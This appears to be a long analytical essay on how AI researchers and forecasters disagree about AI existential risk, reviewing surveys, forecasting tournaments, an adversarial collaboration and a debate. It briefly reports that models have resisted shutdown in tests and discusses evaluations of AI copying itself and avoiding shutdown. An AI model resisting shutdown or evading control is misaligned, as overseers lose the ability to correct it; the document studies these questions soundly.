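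When people replace one objection with another, their opponents often accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if they presented the old objection as decisive and dropped it without saying so, but not if they held the new one all along. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about slow adoption in April 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026, so they didn't invent that argument in response to them. Somebody who dismissed the subject in 2021 because they thought AGI was centuries away, and now dismisses it because hospitals are slow to adopt AI, should explain why their reason changed.

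Some people who worry about AGI risk have also changed their emphasis, from machines that misunderstand what people want to machines that understand but don't care. In its August report, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research, during the same period that METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning line. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold when its tests become too easy, but outsiders will trust the change more if someone other than the company approves it.

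Yampolskiy's list offers a rough check on how much has really closed.

| Objection in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is too far off to matter | Expert-level work came within five years, superintelligence has not |
| AI can't generate novel plans | New proofs contradict it |
| Self-improvement is impossible | AI does part of AI research, under human direction |
| Drives for self-preservation have to be programmed in | Models have resisted shutdown in tests, but people dispute why |
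| We can always turn it off | True so far: OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July |
| Superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic | Untested |
| Let the smarter beings win | A question of value that no test can answer |

Evidence has clearly defeated only one of these seven objections and weakened three others. Most of this progress favours people concerned about AGI risk, but it is limited to what machines can do and how they behave in tests. The whole dispute depends on the objection about catastrophe, which stands where it did in 2021. The Cosmists in de Garis's forecast take the position "Let the smarter beings win", and better machines may well make it more popular.

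## What surveys of AI researchers show

By repeating a 1991 survey question in 2007, Lichter could show that climate scientists had moved towards agreement. People have surveyed AI specialists about human-level machines since at least 2009, but usually with new questions and different respondents each time. Only one series of surveys comes close to measuring whether their views are converging.

### The AI Impacts series

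AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the last two rounds and compares them with the first. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is stricter than most definitions of AGI. Respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

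| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

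The forecast for when machines could do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the roughly fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 round covered six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the original two had much the same opinions as the rest. As of January 2026, AI Impacts had not posted a later round on its blog.

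The dates deserve little trust. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet respondents' forecasts for the two were about 70 years apart. The answers also depended on the format of the question. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and the other half gave the probability for certain fixed years. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years with the first format and in 34 years with the second. That difference is larger than the change in the forecast over the year ChatGPT came out.

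Researchers have also underestimated AI in mathematics and programming. In 2023 they expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but it was already producing such theorems in 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar underestimate in programming. The median expert on its panel predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of the year.

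In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI. Each also answered one of three direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The share who gave at least a 10% chance was 47% when the cause was future AI advances in general, 51% when it was people's inability to control AI, and 41% for the third version. The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from these four results. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the share for that question should be no higher than the share for AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, and chance could explain the four-point gap, but respondents may also have found a named cause easier to imagine.

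In 2023, 68% of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that 68% still saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable.

### One worry each

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, seem to report the opposite. In June and July 2024, their University College London (UCL) team invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv to a survey that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% gave an answer the team classed as existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%).

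The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The final data include 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

The figure of 3% also depends on how finely the team sorted the answers. It used 51 categories, with separate ones for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). For example, an answer that AGI was approaching before people were ready for it counted under safety. Together with existential risk, these categories come to 12% at most, since one answer could fall into up to three of them. That would be more than any single category, but merging the various kinds of misuse in the same way would give almost 25%.

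The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's survey let respondents name only one worry, so it can't show that they were unconcerned about other risks. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* therefore goes too far in answering "Our survey suggests not". Researchers can worry most about one risk and still take others seriously, as AI Impacts' respondents did. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. The two surveys therefore agree fairly well about what researchers worry about most, but only AI Impacts asked how likely they thought extinction was.

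Many researchers also expect both large benefits and large dangers. In a survey by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. The survey was conducted with 2,352 AI scientists and had a response rate of 8%. People with this view will look like optimists when a pollster asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits were at least as large as the risks.

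The results of surveys of other specialists also depend on the question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* lists job disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies' power over their regulators among respondents' top concerns. But according to MIT Sloan, 272 international experts who assessed risks one by one put catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate. That was a Delphi study, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, so any agreement may come partly from the method.

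### The dispute over framing

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an extinction risk. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. Two of the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have also funded a good deal of other work on existential risk.

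Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings. The four wordings produced similar results, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This answers the objection that one badly written sentence produced the result well, but it answers Dietterich less well because all four wordings mention extinction.

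People's estimates of rare events can depend heavily on how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less. Repeating the AI Impacts question with and without such examples would test the framing objection better than rewording it again.

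Surveys by other groups offer a partial check. In a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 answered. In 2022, 36% of a sample of language-technology researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in that field took part. Serious concern therefore appears in other surveys too, but the exact level AI Impacts found may depend on its questionnaire.

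Dietterich's refusal also illustrates the other weakness of the series, which is that 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't take part. Among respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share for everyone invited would be about 6% if none of the nonrespondents would have done so, and about 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give such a high estimate, the share would be about 22%.

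Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias. They paid participants, revealed little about the topic in the invitation, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample. The UCL team didn't pay participants and had a lower response rate. Its result could also be biased in either direction, since people irritated by talk of extinction may have been especially keen to list other worries.

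### A tool or an agent

It is hard to tell from percentages why researchers disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a major conference, and about 10% answered. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

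The answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own, that anyone could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The tool group also wanted AGI sooner.

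In this small sample, a researcher's opinion on a technical matter such as the off switch helps to predict which policy they prefer. Martin found that opinions clustered in the same way among the leading partisans in the fluoridation dispute. But the clusters are correlations between answers, and many respondents fitted neither type neatly. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. These respondents may think the danger is exaggerated but still real enough to study.

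### Do the arguments persuade people, or attract them?

The people in Field's survey who worried least also knew least about AI safety research. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

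The same pattern would appear if people who were already worried went looking for the arguments, or if some third trait made people more likely both to read the arguments and to worry. For example, someone who enjoys thought experiments about very advanced machines may find the literature interesting and its conclusions believable, while someone who trusts only working systems may ignore both. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally blame their concern on ignorance of engineering.

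The correlations are also modest. Knowing instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that the risks are overstated, which means that familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (−0.23 squared). The groups were also small. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them (15%) trusted the off switch. Some of the 26 were safety researchers, who know these terms because of their job. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them rated the statements. If all seven knew the term and none trusted the off switch, the share among the other 19 would be 21%, and the gap between them and people unfamiliar with the term would be 20 points instead of 26.

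Grace and colleagues also found, in a much larger sample, that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. This makes it unlikely that the high estimates come mainly from people who had never considered the question and picked a round number, but it doesn't show whether the thinking or the worry came first.

Interviews give some direct evidence of selection. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the remaining five came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share can't be generalised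 to the whole field, because the team found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through recommendations and its own contacts, including a training programme for safety researchers.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave for their views. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants from the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies, which is a selection effect. They also said that managers there encourage talk of self-improving AI, whereas one academic said that anyone who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Colleagues may therefore influence what people believe, or only what they are willing to say. One researcher who had left such a company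 attributed the view there to the experience of watching earlier objections fail, while more sceptical participants pointed out that the companies need to impress investors.

Working closely with AI doesn't consistently make researchers more or less certain about it. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the researchers nearest to AI are the most uncertain, but three-quarters of their sample worked in universities or research organisations. The company researchers in the interviews work more closely with the most capable systems, and they were more confident about how those systems would develop.

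If knowledge of the arguments were the main cause, concern should have risen throughout the field as the arguments spread. Between 2016 and 2023, the share of AI Impacts respondents who wanted more priority for safety research did rise, from about half to 70%, and respondents came to rate the problem of machines that do "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" as more important. But the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The arguments may have persuaded researchers that the problem deserves work without persuading them that disaster is more likely. In Field's survey, reading a short passage about AI had no significant effect on respondents' opinions, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

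Ignorance of the arguments can't explain why the best-informed people disagree. Field cites estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe that range from 99%, by Yampolskiy, to below 1%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Both men have argued about the subject in public for years. Teaching the arguments to researchers who have never encountered them would probably raise their concern somewhat, but there is little reason to expect it to end the dispute.

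A better study would follow the same researchers for several years. It could test whether reading the literature makes people more worried, by comparing readers and non-readers who started out equally worried, and whether people who are already more worried are more likely to read it.

### Are researchers converging?

The July 2026 paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* predicts that a survey of American and Chinese experts would now produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. The AI Impacts surveys offer little support for convergence so far. They show forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive shifting in the same direction, which doesn't mean that researchers agree more.

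The median can stay the same while opinions spread out or converge. If three researchers answer 1%, 5% and 30%, their median is 5% and their mean is 12%. If they later answer 4%, 5% and 6%, the median is unchanged but the mean falls to 5%. Survey answers changed in a somewhat similar way between 2022 and 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. AI improved quickly and the extinction statement made headlines in the same period, so these falls count against the simple theory that better AI makes everyone more alarmed.

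Part of the fall may reflect a difference in who finished the surveys. Only 73% of the people who began the 2022 survey completed it, compared with 95% in 2023. If worried researchers were more willing to finish a long questionnaire about AI's future, the 2022 figures were too high. Grace and colleagues also warn that the band around their 2023 timeline is narrower because a larger sample makes the average more precise, not because individual forecasts converged.

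Joining the other surveys to this series would produce a trend that never happened.

| Source | When people answered | Result | What they were answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 38% | Gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 3% | Named existential risk as their one greatest worry |
| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 80% | Counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks |

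Each row of the table covers different people and a different question, so the rows shouldn't be read as a single series in which concern collapses within a year and then rises to a record. A researcher's country can also matter, though the evidence on how is mixed. In all three AI Impacts rounds, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those who had studied in North America, but a professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away.

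The most recent survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39% chose faster progress. The two results can't be compared directly unless the surveys' samples and wording match. AI Impacts offered no option to stop, and told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. A researcher might support a slowdown on that condition and oppose one that applied only to their own country. Opinion may still have swung sharply towards caution, since AI has begun to do part of AI research in the meantime, and 1,171 employees of leading AI companies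 signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for tools that would make it possible to control the pace of AI development. But the petition doesn't show how many employees disagreed, because only people who agree with a petition sign it.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking the same panel the same question again, which the other surveys do not do. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat, in which panel members reconsidered a question about AI's long-term impact that they had answered in the summer of 2025. Several more rounds would show whether individual experts come closer to agreement, and whether those who disagreed most at the start change their views at all.

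## Structured attempts to make the two sides agree

Since 2022, researchers have gone beyond surveys by having people who disagree about AI risk discuss it with each other, sometimes for months, and measuring whether their estimates changed. If the dispute were mainly a misunderstanding, these projects should have reduced it.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest of these attempts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the two counts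 may be swapped.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can wait until 2050 or 2100 to be paid, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about those years. Each participant gave an estimate and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer guesses earned better scores.

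At the end the two groups were still far apart on AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views. In May 2023, after GPT-4's release, the institute asked a few forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers. They mostly didn't, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results.

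The groups disagreed less about whether AGI would arrive this century than about what it would do. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI existed by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy to a similar degree. If AGI came by then, the groups would be closer in relative terms, with the experts' estimate six times the superforecasters' instead of about nine, but further apart in absolute terms, with a gap of 5 percentage points instead of about 2.

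The two groups' estimates of the danger from AI differed tenfold, but they agreed more about what to do. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among global risks, both gave AI the largest share. Both evidently thought the world spends too little on reducing that risk.

### Why so few people moved

Karger and colleagues write that the result would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of soon being proved wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

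The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it exceeds human ability should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The participants' overestimates of other people's worry are better evidence, because the participants could have avoided them by listening more carefully.

Many participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote on LessWrong that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers had asked everyone to work on at least 15 questions, which left little time for the few that mattered most to him, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea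 Pearl's mathematical theory of cause and effect, which made the problem seem solvable. But he suspected that the person had several other doubts that they never got to discuss. A participant from the opposite side complained that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, other participants describe slow exchanges in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another wished for video calls.

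The same discussion quotes figures from the full report that are reasons to give the experts' forecasts less weight. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat AI risk as a priority (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). Only about 30 AI experts gave estimates, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

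The superforecasters' low figure has a similar weakness. The participants who were best at guessing other people's answers put the chance of extinction from AI even lower, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts (only five people). This doesn't necessarily mean that better judges were less worried. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better at guessing others' answers only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

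### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find what divides them. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks the 22 participants read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls.

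| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

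The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the gap. The fall from 25% to 20% wasn't due only to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they were reassured that policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The two groups spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and mostly ones that would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person could expect to learn from the answer. One of their examples is a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and who gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two,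 weighted by their chances, is still 25%:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

This is the rule that Dorst uses against predictable polarisation. But the person would learn something either way, and would move by 7.5 points on average. Their uncertainty, measured in bits of entropy (the standard mathematical measure), would fall from 0.81 to an average of 0.77, or by about 5%. An oracle who revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5 to 10% as informative as the oracle, or more.

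A question can inform both sides without bringing them together. In the matching example, a sceptic at 1% also gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. If both people had the same event in mind and it happened, the gap between them would shrink from 24 points to less than 3. If it didn't happen, which both consider four times as likely, the gap would grow to more than 29. Weighted by those chances, the average gap is still 24 points. An event that reassured one person and alarmed the other would be odd, but the arithmetic works the same way for any event. Two people can expect an answer to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is, so good cruxes are events that one side expects and the other doesn't.

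The best question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive answer would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned would be reassured by a negative answer, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

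Even that small gain requires both sides to accept METR's finding. People already dispute what it means when a model resists shutdown in a test, and a sceptic who promised in 2023 to respond to a demonstration may decide in 2029 that the testers set it up badly.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public debate, were not strong cruxes. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Research that answered one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's minds. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would probably already disagree less.

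### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups gave much closer estimates when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The sceptics put the chance of such harms at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

The question changed both the period and the outcome, so the answers can't show that the two sides differ only about timing. The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to machines would not count. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of losing control, and some of the apparent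 agreement may come from counting harms that the strict definition left out.

Timing can still affect which policies people support. Both groups expected AI to beat people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median sceptic expected it to take more than three further centuries for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world, while the median concerned participant expected that by 2045. Some sceptics said that machines would also need strong physical abilities, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people. Someone who expects trouble in 2450 can support research now and see no reason for a ban.

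Not all the sceptics drew that conclusion. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". Such people might vote with the concerned even if a pollster counted them as sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group's starting point was the many species that died out after humans arrived, such as large mammals on most continents. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

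Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about whether people worried about AI should be faulted for relying on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that their position requires such arguments, because sceptics can point to a past in which no machine has threatened humanity, while anyone who expects a break with that past needs a theory to explain it. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that proponents should take it as a strong warning when such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records.

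### Facts, forecasts or values

If the two groups wanted different things, no amount of evidence would bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether this was the case without recruiting participants. They used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026 into five kinds of premises. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers used the models to search those pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

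| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the small remainder. The guests talked mostly about present facts but disagreed mostly about causes and the future. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about present technology. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and thinks many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, just as countermeasures have followed other inventions. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

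Values mattered more when the guests discussed AI companions. One guest cited reductions in loneliness, and another doubted that contact with a machine was the right kind of benefit to measure. That debate was small, and the difference could be due to chance, but the result suggests that the method can detect a conflict of values.

The podcast evidence has limits. One host chose all the guests, and people don't always state their real reasons. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted, but their check did not cover the later judgement of where two speakers conflict.

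The method could also miss disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, because few people spell that out in an interview. But the adversarial collaboration also pointed more to disagreement about forecasts and causes than to moral conflict. So far, the dispute looks different from the one de Garis predicted, in which people accept that the machines may be lethal but disagree about whether to build them.

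Koçak and colleagues think this leaves room for progress, because people can update forecasts as evidence arrives and test causal claims. They also warn that the disagreement could harden into one about identity before that happens.

### Judging the sides by their track records

One could also wait and see which group predicts AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been answered by mid-2025, and finds that both had underestimated AI.

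| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of these results between two and four times as much probability. If the four results were independent, an onlooker's odds that the experts understood AI progress better should rise about 65-fold. But they are not independent, because all four came from language models improving faster than people expected. A fairer increase might be closer to threefold.

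Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in removing carbon dioxide from the air, and were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect more from technology in their own field, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate.

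The people most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to 45 short-run questions. As expected, then, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with a person's view of long-term risk, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

The superforecasters' records are still a problem for the argument that people concerned about AGI risk should defer to them. Those records come mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and the superforecasters were more surprised than the experts by a technology that advanced unusually fast. However, their errors were about what AI would be able to do, and they already thought AGI was likely by 2100 when they put the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

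More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, an onlooker should multiply the odds in the experts' favour by 9. If he doesn't, the onlooker should lower those odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.92 (0.91 divided by 0.99), because both groups thought this outcome much more likely.

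The main forecasts are even harder to score. If humanity survives to 2100, its survival will favour an estimate of 0.38% over one of 3% by a factor of only 1.03. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves described forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), because feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by paying people for knowing what others believe, but those beliefs may be false.

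The institute's newer expert panel surveys the same people again, so it may at least show whether those who predict AI well over several years start to hold similar views of the risk. Nobody has yet shown that they do. The institute leaves open how much to trust one side's predictions about 2100, even if that side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

### A vote before and after

Forecasters spend weeks on a question, but most people spend no more than an evening hearing the arguments. On 22 June 2023, an audience in Toronto voted on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

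In Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The vote then swung 3 points against the motion, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the organisers' rules, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion.

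Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the 3-point swing measures only the net change. It would have been the same if 20% had switched one way and 17% the other. The voting system also failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. If LeCun's supporters were slightly more likely to reply, that alone could have produced the result. The median swing in the series' other debates is 6 points, and the largest is 28.

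The speakers were partly answering different questions. LeCun accepted that a badly designed superintelligence could be dangerous, but said nobody would be foolish enough to build one. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that somebody would prevent it. Mitchell doubted such machines were coming in the foreseeable future, and called the subject a distraction from present harms. Listeners had to vote yes or no, even if they agreed with parts of all three positions.

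### People who changed their minds

Some individuals have changed their views considerably. Bengio said at the debate that he had thought superintelligence was far off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel brought his forecast for superintelligence forward, citing AI's results in mathematics. Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize founders who called stories of doom unfalsifiable, still gave later dates in a debate on 27 November, when the same results were public. Patel's change was also about timing, and someone can expect superintelligence sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

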